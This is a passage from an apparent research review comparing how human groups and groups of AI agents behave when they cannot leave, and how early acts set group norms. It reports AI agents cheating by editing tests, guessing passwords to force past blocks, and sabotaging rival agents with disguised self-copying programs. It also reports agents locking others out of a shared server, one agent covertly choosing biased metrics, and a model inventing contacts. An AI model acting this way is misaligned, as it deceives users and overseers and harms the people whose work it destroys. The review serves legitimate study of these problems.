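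Early expulsion leads to another cycle. Players who expel free-riders remove them from the group, but ordinary contributors then outcompete these players because they don't spend resources on monitoring. Once nobody is monitoring, free-riding becomes advantageous again. Cooperation was highest when players expelled free-riders immediately.

The model assumes that the group identifies free-riders correctly. A real group can expel the wrong person, as happened when agents in the AI Village voted out a colleague that a technical failure had disabled. A majority can also use the threat of expulsion to silence a critic or make someone put up with abuse, particularly if that person has nowhere else to go. The power to expel members is therefore no substitute for letting them leave.

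### People who cannot easily leave

Tepper (2000), in *Consequences of Abusive Supervision*, surveyed employees twice, six months apart. Those who reported abuse by their supervisors, such as ridicule, were more likely to have quit by the second survey. Among those who stayed, abuse was associated with lower satisfaction and more distress. Some of these associations were stronger for people who thought they would struggle to find another job.

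This suggests that feeling trapped makes abuse harder to bear. It doesn't show whether supervisors are more abusive towards people who can't leave, because Tepper studied how abuse affects its victims. The employees also rated both their supervisors and their own well-being, so those who were already unhappy may have judged their supervisors more harshly.

The best evidence that exit reduces harm comes from divorce law. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) found that domestic violence fell considerably in American states that began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, compared with states that did not. Some of the fall may have happened because violent couples separated, but the change also gave spouses a credible threat to leave. However, states did not change their laws at random, and a marriage is a very small group.

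Isolated crews show that people who cannot leave can live together for a long time without becoming violent. In the Mars-500 project, six men spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft near Moscow. Basner and colleagues (2014) reported that the two most stressed and exhausted men accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported. Two others showed no psychological problems. The crew reported conflicts with mission control far more often than with each other, which suggests that a confined group can direct its frustration at outsiders.

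Palinkas and Suedfeld (2008) also found mixed effects in *Psychological Effects of Polar Expeditions*. People who stayed at polar stations often slept badly and became tense with each other, but many also gained confidence from coping.

These crews were far from typical, because organisers screen the members, who share a goal and know roughly when the mission will end. Winter crews also live with darkness and monotony, which could cause bad moods even if people were free to leave, and neither study included a similar crew that could go home early. The crews do show, however, that being unable to leave isn't enough to make a group turn on itself.

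### Two mock prisons

The most famous evidence that confinement leads to cruelty is also among the weakest. In 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and colleagues randomly assigned male students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. They planned a two-week study but stopped it after six days. Guards had humiliated prisoners and woken them at night, and the staff had released several distressed prisoners early. Zimbardo concluded that the situation had overwhelmed ordinary young men.

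According to Zimbardo, one prisoner returned from a meeting with the staff and told the others that nobody could quit. If they believed him, that could explain why some put up with so much. But the guards, who did the harm, went home after their shifts. They also had uniforms and almost complete power over the prisoners, so the study can't separate the effect of having no exit from the effect of having no power.

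Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, examined the archives and interviewed 15 participants. The staff gave the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners and did not tell the guards that they were research subjects too. Some guards could reasonably have thought their job was to help produce a result. The researchers also borrowed heavily from a mock prison that Zimbardo's students had run three months earlier, and their data collection was incomplete and biased. As at Robbers Cave, it is hard to know what the participants would have done without the staff's encouragement.

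The BBC prison study had a very different outcome. Reicher and Haslam (2006, *Rethinking the Psychology of Tyranny*) divided 15 men into guards and prisoners in a purpose-built prison while the BBC filmed them. They did not tell the guards how to behave. The guards disagreed about using their authority and never became a united group.

At first, the prisoners believed that good behaviour could earn them promotion to guard, and they mostly looked after their own interests. On the third day, after one promotion, the researchers announced that there would be no more. The prisoners then began to see themselves as a group and challenged the guards together. A few days later, they broke out of their cell and the guards' authority collapsed. Guards and prisoners set up a commune, but some members soon stopped following its rules. A few of the men planned a harsher regime with themselves in charge,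 and the researchers ended the study early.

Promotion would have let prisoners leave their group, though not the prison. When the researchers ruled out further promotions, the prisoners turned from individual escape to collective protest, much as Hirschman's theory would predict. The men knew they were being filmed for television, which may have restrained the guards, and all 15 belonged to a single group, so the study provides only one observation. Still, the two studies suggest that what happens in a closed group depends heavily on whether the people in charge encourage abuse and whether those under them can organise.

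## What AI agents do when they cannot leave

Some AI agents cheat much less on an impossible task when they have a way to stop, but those agents were working alone. Nobody seems to have compared how often members of the same group harm each other with and without a way to leave. Researchers have let agents choose between groups and have watched agents fight over a server, but within each study every agent had the same options for leaving.

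### What leaving means for an agent

A person who quits a job can go home and look for another, but an AI agent has no life outside its task. When it quits, the software stops asking it for actions, and that copy of the model usually ends. Leaving can spare an agent from dealing with the others, but it can't give the agent anything better to do unless the operator has set up another group for it to join. What an agent loses by leaving depends on its goal. An agent told to finish a job, for example, fails at it by leaving.

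| Way out | What the agent does | Cost to an agent with orders to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a conversation | Closes the exchange so that the other side can't reply | Whatever it still needed from the other side |
| Declining a task | Refuses at the start or stops partway | The whole task, including any work already done |
| Moving to another group | Keeps working with different partners | Little, unless the goal depends on the old group |
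| Handing the matter to a person | Pauses or stops, and reports the problem | Time, and perhaps the task if nobody answers |

Handing a problem to a person is only partly exit. The agent may go back to work once the person has decided, so it is also using what Hirschman called voice.

An operator can block exit with software that ignores an agent's attempts to stop and asks it for the next action. More often, the operator only tells the agent to finish the task. The agent could still stop, but a model that follows instructions closely may act as if it had no choice.

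### Stopping a task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models ordinary programming tasks with automatic tests changed to contradict the written instructions. For example, a function for finding prime numbers might have to reject the number seven to pass. An agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them.

The agents already had instructions to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. But the software required a fixed number of turns and sent the agents back to work after each failed attempt. In the harder set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and o3 49%. The researchers then gave the agents a phrase that would flag the task for a human and end the run at once. Cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about half the time, changed much less.

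This is the clearest comparison of the same models with and without a way out. It suggests that permission to stop has little effect if the software keeps prompting for another attempt. The phrase may also have worked as a hint that calling a human was an acceptable response to a faulty task. These agents worked alone, so their cheating deceived a user rather than harming other agents.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested the option to quit separately from instructions about when to use it. Twelve models were given 144 simulated tasks, involving bank accounts and door locks, for example, in which the user's request left out something important. In one version, the instructions didn't mention quitting. In another, the agent was told it could quit whenever it wanted. In the third, it was ordered to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or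 needed more information. Another language model scored the safety of each agent's conduct from 0 to 3. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Safety, no mention of quitting | Safety, may quit | Safety, must quit if unsure | Tasks quit, may quit | Tasks quit, must quit if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 34% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 30% | 58% |
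| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 1% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 1% | 0% |

Across all 12 models, the bare option to quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average, compared with 0.40 for the orders to quit. The orders also told the agents to be careful, so only the 0.17 measures the effect of being able to quit. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a "compulsion to act" that the bare option wasn't enough to overcome. Caution reduced helpfulness only slightly on average, although GPT-4o's score fell from 1.16 to 0.85 when it had orders to quit.

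If the agents in a group are all reluctant to stop, giving them an exit may not change much. In experiments, the threat of leaving restrains people because they expect others to carry it out. An agent that almost never leaves gives the other agents no such reason to behave.

Agents that don't stop sometimes try to force their way past an obstacle. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests when blocked coding agents should ask for help. It draws on 19,371 recorded runs of software repair in closed environments, where the researchers had planted faults and restricted access. In some runs, agents tried to guess passwords, open protected files or weaken the tests. Another agent working on the same files can also be an obstacle, and forcing a way past it would mean harming a member of the group.

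### Leaving a conversation

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, studied whether models would leave a conversation if they could. They had three openly available models reply to each user message in real conversations between people and chatbots. The models could leave by using a software tool or by writing a set phrase. In a third version, the researchers inserted a question about whether the model wanted to leave.

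Models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. These rates are probably too high. Models left more often when a different model had written the earlier replies, which may have inflated the rates up to fourfold, and about 22% of the departures in response to the direct question were false alarms. Ensign and colleagues estimate that the true range is 0.06% to 7%.

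Some models left when users were abusive or asked for something harmful, but also when the topic was disgusting or a user insisted on playing the assistant. One model left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, apparently because it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information. An agent's departure is therefore not good evidence that anyone has mistreated it.

Leaving and refusing were partly separate. The researchers estimate that models left without refusing the request in up to 13% of the real conversations. The researchers also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, on two small Qwen models. Jailbreaks made the models refuse less but leave more, and the estimated rate of leaving without refusing rose from at most 2% to as much as 34%. Perhaps a model that can't refuse leaves instead. But a jailbreak also fills the conversation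 with manipulative text, which could itself be a reason to leave.

Ensign and colleagues speculate that AI systems, like people, are more likely to act out in situations that conflict with their preferences. This comes close to predicting that agents will behave worse when they can't leave. Their experiments don't test this, because they measured how often models left rather than how models behaved when they had to stay. In addition, the other party was a human user rather than another agent.

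Companies had already built ways for chatbots to leave conversations. Microsoft's Bing Chat had instructions to end tense or confrontational conversations, and users complained that it did so too often. Auren, an app based on Claude, could block a user temporarily or permanently.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end chats in its consumer products. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains the decision mainly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters, but stresses that Anthropic is very unsure whether it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had avoided harmful tasks, shown what looked like distress when users kept asking for harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could.

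Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It is instructed not to leave if someone may be about to harm themselves or others. After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send anything more in it, but can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

This makes Claude's exit a weak threat. An abusive user loses one conversation and can start another with a new copy of the same model within seconds. In experiments on people, leaving was also less effective when the group could easily replace whoever left, and an operator can replace an agent more easily than an employer can replace a worker. Claude can still end an abusive conversation, which is what Anthropic designed the option to do. Anthropic's announcement included no data on whether users became less abusive.

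### Choosing a group

The closest test of movement between groups of agents is a public goods game with two groups to choose from. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran it with seven copies of one model for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could punish and reward each other or a group whose members could not. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6, and the members shared it equally. If a group has $n$ members who contribute $C$ tokens in total, a member who contributes $c$ ends this stage with

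$$20 - c + \frac{1.6\,C}{n}.$$

If all seven agents join the same group and contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the other six contribute gets about 47, so it gains by free-riding.

Punishment can make free-riding unprofitable. Members of the punishing group had another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. If each of the six contributors spends one token on punishing the free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and ends up with about 29, less than it would have earned by contributing. It can avoid this next time by moving to the group without punishment.

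According to the paper, only the punishing group received the extra 20 tokens, but the reported earnings are so high that they make sense only if everyone got the tokens. If so, the tokens probably gave agents no incentive to join that group.

| Model | Choices of the punishing group | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
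| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The first four models, which answer without a separate reasoning stage, all cooperated fairly well. The reasoning models generally contributed less and avoided the punishing group more often. In groups of o1-mini, contributions eventually fell to zero. One o1-mini agent explained that, with nothing to enforce cooperation, contributing zero tokens would maximise its own payoff.

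The pattern has exceptions. The medium version of o3-mini always chose the punishing group but contributed only about half its tokens, a fixed amount that didn't depend on what the others did. GPT-4o-mini chose the group without punishment in about two rounds out of five and never free-rode. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times, but o1-preview and the high version of o3-mini only once each. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current reasoning models.

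The models rarely punished each other, although they could easily do so. In the human experiment the game was based on, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. Every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished.

Being able to move may have protected free-riders more than their victims. An agent that disliked punishment could go where nobody could punish it. A contributor could leave a group of free-riders, but the software gave every agent a new label each round, so the contributor couldn't avoid a particular free-rider or follow a reliable partner. No agent could leave the game. Measuring the effect of being able to move would also have required groups of agents that had to stay where they were.

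Several other simulations let agents move without testing the effect of moving. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), eight agents played a public goods game on a network and could sometimes drop a connection or make a new one, under the same rule in every condition. Players in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) could end a match and move to a new opponent, but the study didn't examine this option in depth. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) includes a single simulation in which agents entered a bar together and some then left as a group. Those outside enjoyed talking to each other, and those inside had more room. These agents lost almost nothing by leaving, which is rarely true of an agent with a job to finish.

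### Three agents and one server

Agents had a much stronger reason to stay in place in an experiment whose results Anthropic published in August 2026. Each run used three copies of one Claude model, and each copy was told to rewrite the same program in a different language. Anthropic based the experiment on something it had seen in real use. The copies worked from separate virtual machines (simulated computers), and the program ran on a fourth. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each model.

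An agent could stop at any time, but doing so would fail its user. If it continued, it had to work against two other agents that kept undoing its work. Agents running on every model Anthropic tested resorted to sabotage. They wrote hostile programs that copied themselves, and gave these programs harmless names to hide them from the other agents. Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended.

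In some runs, one agent won by force, cutting off the others' access to the shared machine. An agent running on Mythos Preview considered doing this and noted that it was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that risk against an endless fight that would make the program unusable.

Other runs ended in passivity, which Anthropic defines as all but one agent refusing to take part any longer. With three agents, that means two gave up and the third got its way. A truce required all three to agree to stand down or to settle the matter another way. The remaining runs were still unsettled after four hours.

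Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs, whereas the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. But before reaching a truce, agents running on the Mythos models often locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated.

We can describe these endings in terms of exit and voice, although Anthropic doesn't do so. Passivity is a kind of exit, since the agents stop taking part without needing anyone's consent, but it leaves the task unfinished. Asking a human to decide is voice. Many truces included such a request, along with apologies that the agents left in notes with the code. Winning by force resembles expulsion, because one agent decides that the others have to go.

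This is only an interpretation, because Anthropic gave every agent the same ability to stop and the same orders to finish. The results can't show whether the agents would have fought less with explicit permission to walk away, or more if the software had prevented them from giving up. The ability to leave also can't explain the differences between models, since it was the same for all of them. Anthropic suspects that the more peaceful models were better at considering what the other agents wanted, and more willing to stop and defer to a human.

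The passive endings also show a limit to what exit can do. In the experiments on people, the threat to leave worked because the person left behind lost money. Here, the last agent gained when the others left, because it could finish its own version without interference. Exit may end a conflict over a single prize, but an agent that expects its rivals to leave has a reason to fight harder.

Calling in a human avoids this problem, as long as somebody answers. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter themselves by comparing how well the program performed in each language. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version, and warned itself not to be seen doing so. The other two agents lost and gave up gracefully. That ended the conflict, but a contest that two users hadn't agreed to lost them the work they had asked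 for.

### A simulated prison

*I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), an older study, took its setting from the Stanford prison experiment. One agent played a guard and the other a prisoner who wanted either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The researchers ran 2,000 conversations using five open models, but two of the models kept confusing the roles, so the analysis covers 993 usable conversations from the other three.

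Each conversation had exactly 19 messages, ten from the guard and nine from the prisoner, so neither could end it early. The researchers told some guards to be abusive and others to be respectful, and gave the rest no personality. Prisoners were told to be rebellious or peaceful, or were given no personality. A separate program judged whether each message was toxic.

The guard's personality had the largest effect on toxicity. Compared with a guard with no set personality, an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by about 25 percentage points, and a respectful guard lowered it by about 12. A rebellious prisoner raised it by about ten points. Some messages were toxic even when neither agent had a set personality, so the roles alone were enough to produce some abuse. Guards were slightly more toxic towards peaceful prisoners than towards those with no set personality.

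Giving the prisoner the goal of escaping made almost no difference to the abuse. Many prisoners with this goal never tried to persuade the guard. Among Llama 3 prisoners, about 91% never mentioned escaping, and the guard let the prisoner go in only 3% of the conversations.

The abuse usually stayed level, or peaked early and then declined. If being stuck together had made the agents turn on each other, it should have grown as the conversation went on. In most conversations, one agent's hostility also didn't predict the other's next message. The abuse seems to have come more from the parts the agents were playing than from their interaction. The models may have been imitating prison stories from their training data. Some were told in their instructions that the study was based on Zimbardo's, though this had only a minor effect.

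Every conversation was fixed at nineteen messages, which left little time for a conflict to develop. The study shows that models available in 2024 could produce abuse when cast as prison guards, but it does not show what would have happened if the prisoner could have left.

### The AI Village

The AI Village has kept agents together for much longer. It has run every weekday since April 2025, and its agents keep their memories from one goal to the next. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* reports that agents rarely leave. Some go because a company has shut down their model, and the organisers have retired a few that couldn't use the software or kept disrupting the others.

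An agent in the Village can stop working for a while, but the software keeps prompting it to return. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was struggling with technical problems, it kept promising to make progress, then quit 80 minutes early. Kozobarich reports that only repeated reminders brought it back to work, and that the organisers eventually added an automatic message for idle agents.

Even so, the group has stayed mostly cooperative. Agents have raised money for charity, organised an event in a park and built websites together. They sometimes help each other even when they are supposed to compete. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes a contest to play the most games, in which agents announced which games they were beating. Others copied them and got higher scores than they would have alone.

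The agents were less friendly when they competed to run the most profitable online shop. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary written by a language model, describes one agent flooding a publishing site with articles and another offering discounts. Tekofsky reports that Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126, compared with about $40 for each of its competitors. Losing had no lasting consequences for the agents, because the organisers moved on to a new goal.

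Much of the harm in the Village came from mistakes. The group lost more than eight hours because the model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and convinced the other agents that it was real. Gemini 2.5 Pro believed for two weeks that it was trapped, but it was clicking in the wrong place. It responded by publishing a plea for help, which is a form of voice. Its complaints about broken software also led other agents to doubt their own computers.

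The agents were most suspicious of each other during the sabotage game. DeepSeek noticed some badly indented code by GPT-5 and wrongly decided that the spaces contained a hidden message, and the agents voted GPT-5 out. The organisers had told the agents that there might be saboteurs among them, so this suspicion came more from the rules than from months of living together.

The Village suggests that agents can go more than a year without becoming consistently hostile, even in a group they can't choose to leave. Tekofsky warns that it is not a controlled experiment, and it covers only one group. The agents usually have a common goal or separate projects, and nothing in the Village makes them compete to stay alive. Human crews in isolated stations also lived together without violence, but their organisers had screened them beforehand. The Village's organisers did their screening later, by removing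 o3 after months of repeated false claims. The group might have become less friendly if o3 had stayed.

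## How early behaviour sets norms in human groups

The first few members of a new group influence how the others behave, sometimes even after those first members have left. The best experiments show this for harmless judgments and for rude comments online. There is much less direct evidence that a bad start makes members of a lasting group turn on each other, and several things can erode an early norm.

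### How a first act becomes a norm

Suppose one member of a new team mocks a colleague's idea at the first meeting. The others don't yet know what the team tolerates, and if nobody objects, they learn that mockery is acceptable. Someone else tries it the following week. By the fourth meeting, mockery is normal, and a member who wants it to stop has to explain why.

In *The Development and Enforcement of Group Norms*, the management researcher Daniel Feldman (1984) listed primacy, where a group's early behaviour sets its norms, as one of four ways that norms form. The others are explicit statements by a manager or colleague, critical events in the group's history, and habits that members bring from earlier groups. Feldman also argued that groups mostly enforce norms that help the group survive, make behaviour predictable, spare members embarrassment or express what the group values. Mockery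 embarrasses people, which counts against it becoming an enforced norm.

A description can also turn into a rule as people pass it on. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025), four generations of participants passed on texts that originally only described a danger, such as purple berries being poisonous to yellow creatures called Glerks. New norms emerged as they did so.

People sometimes copy others even when they can see that the others are wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, actors gave false answers about the length of a line, and the real participants made errors in 36.8% of those trials. *The power of social influence* (2023) cites a review of 44 replications in which the average error rate was 25%. Most answers were still correct, and we expect a first act to have more influence when people have little other information.

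### A light that seems to move

Muzafer Sherif studied this kind of uncertainty almost two decades before the Robbers Cave camp. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to move because the viewer has nothing to compare it with. For *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), the basis of his 1936 book *The Psychology of Social Norms*, Sherif tested 19 people alone and asked each to estimate 100 times how far the light moved. Each person settled on their own standard, with median estimates ranging from about a third of an inch to more than nine inches.

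Sherif then had people call out their estimates where they could hear each other. Four pairs judged alone for one session and together for the next three. Four other pairs did three sessions together and then one alone. The table shows the gap between the two partners' median estimates, in inches.

| Order of sessions | First session | Third session together | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
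| Alone, then together | 2.01–6.81 | 0.34–0.77 | – |
| Together, then alone | 0.02–0.07 | 0.02–0.20 | 0.18–0.73 |

Partners who started together agreed at once, and they largely kept the shared standard when they later judged alone. Those who had already formed their own standards moved closer to each other but didn't agree as fully. Groups of three behaved much the same way. The first standard a person forms seems to shape their later judgements, whether or not it came from a group.

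A norm can also be planted deliberately. For *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937), Sherif paired each of seven people with an accomplice whose estimates stayed close to a distance chosen in advance, from two inches for the first person to eight for the last. When the seven later judged alone, each person's median estimate was within an inch of that distance. One participant resented the accomplice's steady answers and tried to be independent, but 47 of the 50 estimates that person made alone still fell within the accomplice's range.

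A partner who compromises may produce a firmer norm than one who never adjusts. *Behavioral and neuro-cognitive bases for emergence of norms and socially shared realities* (2022) compared the two in an experiment with 28 people. Both kinds of partner shifted people's estimates, but the estimates became far more consistent after people had been paired with a partner who adjusted in return.

### A norm that outlives its founders

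Sherif thought such a planted standard was fragile and might break down after enough judgments. Jacobs and Campbell (1961) tested how long such a standard could last as a group's members changed. They filled small groups mostly with accomplices who exaggerated how far the light moved. They then replaced the accomplices with newcomers one at a time, and later replaced the newcomers too. Each replacement began a new "generation".

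Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) report in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* that clear traces of the exaggeration remained for about four or five generations after the last accomplice had left. During that time, people were repeating a falsehood to newcomers who had never met an accomplice. Estimates then returned to the level reported by groups without accomplices.

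The norm probably faded because newcomers heard the older members' estimates but also saw the light themselves, and adjusted their own estimates towards what they saw. If each generation kept 60% of the exaggeration, only about 8% would be left after five generations. In a later version by Zucker (1977), which Mesoudi and Whiten also describe, newcomers copied the norm more faithfully when the instructions stressed that they belonged to an organisation.

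A norm that pays may last longer than an arbitrary one. Baum, Richerson and colleagues, in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties* (2004), had groups of four students solve word puzzles and replaced one student every 12 minutes. A puzzle on a red card earned each student 10 cents. One on a blue card earned 25 cents, but then the group had to wait. Since a puzzle took about a minute, red earned about 10 cents a minute, while blue with a wait of $w$ minutes earned about

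$$\frac{25}{1 + w} \text{ cents a minute.}$$

That comes to 12.5 cents with a one-minute wait and 6.25 cents with a three-minute wait. With the longer wait, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation, although blue looked better at first sight. With the shorter wait, groups leaned only weakly towards blue and kept switching. Older members told newcomers what to choose, sometimes with a false explanation. If stealing makes the thieves richer, newcomers to a corrosive group might discover this for themselves, so the norm would not depend on faithful copying.

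### Norms in working groups

Members of real teams arrive with habits from other teams. Bettenhausen and Murnighan (1985), in *The Emergence of Norms in Competitive Decision-Making Groups*, observed new groups bargaining and proposed that people first treat an unfamiliar situation like one they already know. If members' past experiences suggest the same behaviour, a norm forms with hardly any discussion. Otherwise, they have to work out a shared approach, often without discussing it openly, and a later challenge can reopen the question. A rude first act should therefore matter less in a team whose members all come from polite teams.

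In *Time and Transition in Work Teams*, Gersick (1988) followed eight teams whose projects lasted between a week and six months. Each team settled on an approach at its first meeting and kept it until about halfway to the deadline, however long the project was. The team then replaced that approach with a new one, often after looking to outsiders for guidance.

Gersick's eight teams mostly changed how they did their work, which is different from how members treat each other. If the finding also applies to conduct, a group can correct a bad start, and the middle of a project is a good time to do it. A group without a deadline might never get that opportunity.

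### Spirals and bad apples

Andersson and Pearson (1999), in *Tit for Tat?*, explain how minor rudeness could grow into open aggression. They define incivility as mild disrespect whose intent is unclear, such as ignoring a colleague's greeting. The colleague thinks this is unfair, gets angry and is rude in return. The first person, who may have meant nothing by it, now has a grievance too. The exchanges can continue for a long time, or escalate until one side feels personally attacked and retaliates with a threat or worse. Bystanders may copy the behaviour and start exchanges of their own.

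This spiral happens only if the target notices the slight, considers it unfair and wants to respond. Either person can end it by apologising, giving the other the benefit of the doubt or walking away. Andersson and Pearson expect spirals to be more common among hot-tempered people and in informal workplaces, where it is harder to tell what counts as disrespect.

*How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Felps, Mitchell and Byington, 2006) describes a different route, which starts with a "bad apple" who persistently shirks, spreads gloom or insults people. Colleagues first try to change the offender's behaviour or exclude them. If they lack the power to do either, they become defensive, which can mean withdrawing, losing their temper or giving up on the group. The damage is worse when members depend on each other to do their work. Felps et al. consider the situation most dangerous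 when colleagues can't leave or expel anyone.

Both papers argue from earlier research rather than reporting experiments, and they suggest different remedies. Removing a bad apple should help because the others are mainly reacting to that person, but if a spiral has given other members grievances against each other, removing whoever started it may do little.

### Generous and stingy beginnings

Public goods games measure more directly how early behaviour affects later behaviour. *First impressions are more important than early intervention* (Engel, Beckenkamp and colleagues, 2014) combined 28 experiments with 1,532 people to test part of the "broken windows" theory of crime, which holds that visible minor disorder encourages worse disorder. Participants played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. They received 20 tokens each round, and each token they contributed to the group paid every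 member 0.4 tokens.

In games without punishment, each extra token that the other three members gave on average in the first round predicted that a player would give half a token more in later rounds. A player's own first contribution predicted less, 0.37 tokens for each token given. The first round's effect was still measurable in the ninth round and disappeared only in the last. But contributions declined even in groups that began with high contributions.

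When players could punish each other, contributions held up, but being punished in the first round made little difference to how much a player gave later. Players punished in that round gave about 0.6 tokens more per round afterwards, roughly the same as if the other three had each given 1.4 tokens more at the start. From the seventh round, Engel and colleagues could no longer distinguish the effect of early punishment from zero. However, players could punish each other throughout, which may have kept people contributing whether or not they had been punished early.

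Engel and colleagues call the effect of first impressions causal. Players were grouped at random, which gives the claim some support, but they chose their own contributions. People who are generous in the first round tend to stay generous, so players may have been responding to continued generosity more than to the first round. Engel and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for each player's own previous contribution, and the effect remained. To isolate the effect of the first contribution, researchers would have to set it themselves.

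### A bad mood and bad first comments

Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) did this in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, and also varied people's mood. They had 667 Americans take a quiz and then comment on an article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton. People given an easy quiz averaged 11.2 correct answers out of 15, while those given a hard one averaged 1.9. Everyone was told that a typical score was eight. In a questionnaire, people who had taken the hard quiz reported feeling angrier and more tense.

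The first three comments under the article were either hostile or civil. Two raters, who didn't know which version a participant had seen, judged all 791 new posts. They counted a post as trolling if it was offensive, irrelevant or likely to provoke anger. The table shows the share of posts they counted as trolling.

| | Civil first comments | Hostile first comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
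| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

A bad mood alone raised the rate by 14 percentage points, and hostile first comments alone raised it by 12. If the two effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 61%. It was 68%, but a seven-point difference could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that a bad mood and hostile first comments each make people behave worse, but not that either makes the other more harmful.

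Trolling was about as common late in a discussion as early on, so the hostile opening had a lasting effect but didn't set off the kind of escalation that Andersson and Pearson describe. The effect may have lasted only because later participants could still read the first comments. The study didn't test whether it would persist once those comments were gone, as a norm should.

The study also defined trolling broadly. An off-topic remark about another candidate counted, which helps explain why the rate was 35% even under the best conditions. Failing a quiz is only a rough substitute for scarcity or threat, because participants weren't competing for anything and all got the same pay.

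Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 16.5 million posts on the news site CNN.com, where users could flag abusive comments. When the first post in a discussion was flagged, 3.1% of later posts by other people were also flagged, compared with 1.7% when it wasn't. The difference also appeared between discussions under the same article, where the rates were 9.6% and 5.9%, so it wasn't only because some articles make readers angrier than others.

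A newcomer's post was also more likely to be flagged when more of the first four posts in the thread had been flagged. The rate was 2% when none of the four had been flagged, 7% when one had and 49% when all four had. When only one had been flagged, the fifth post was more likely to be flagged if that one came immediately before it. An early insult may do much of its damage by provoking the next one. If so, removing it quickly could prevent much of what follows.

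### What weakens an early norm

New members can dilute a norm, but members who leave may carry it into other groups. On CNN.com, people with no flagged posts of their own who had taken part in a thread containing someone else's were slightly more likely to be flagged in their next discussion (2.2% compared with 1.7%). Cheng and colleagues attribute some of this to lingering bad moods. People whose own post had been flagged were less likely to be flagged again the longer they waited before posting.

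Sanctions can reverse a group's first preference. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a game by Gürerk and colleagues (2006), later adapted for AI agents, in which people chose between a group with punishment and a group without it. About a third chose the group with punishment at first, but almost everyone had joined it by the end. Sanctions are less reliable if offenders can take revenge. In the games that Engel and colleagues analysed, contributions rose slightly from round to round when players could punish safely and fell slightly when punished players could retaliate.

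Who misbehaves first can matter too. In *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009) had an actor cheat openly on a paid test in a room full of students. Cheating became more common when the actor seemed to be a fellow student, and less common when the actor wore the shirt of a rival university. The students cheated the experimenter rather than each other, so the result may not carry over to harm within a group. Sherif's first group experiments also show that people can influence each other without any special standing, because the members had no established relationship and their estimates still converged.

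## How the first messages shape groups of AI agents

An early message can steer a group of AI agents because it stays in the text that the others read before they reply. Experiments show this clearly for answers to test questions and for harmless conventions such as an agreed name. In one experiment, a hostile first reply also made neutral agents write more toxic messages. A bad norm would require agents to keep harming each other after the message that started it is gone, and there is no comparable evidence of that.

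### From one message to a pattern

A language model writes its reply by continuing the text in its context. In a shared chat, the second agent reads the first agent's message, the third reads that message and the reply to it, and so on. An insult in the first message can therefore influence the fourth agent both directly and through the replies it provoked.

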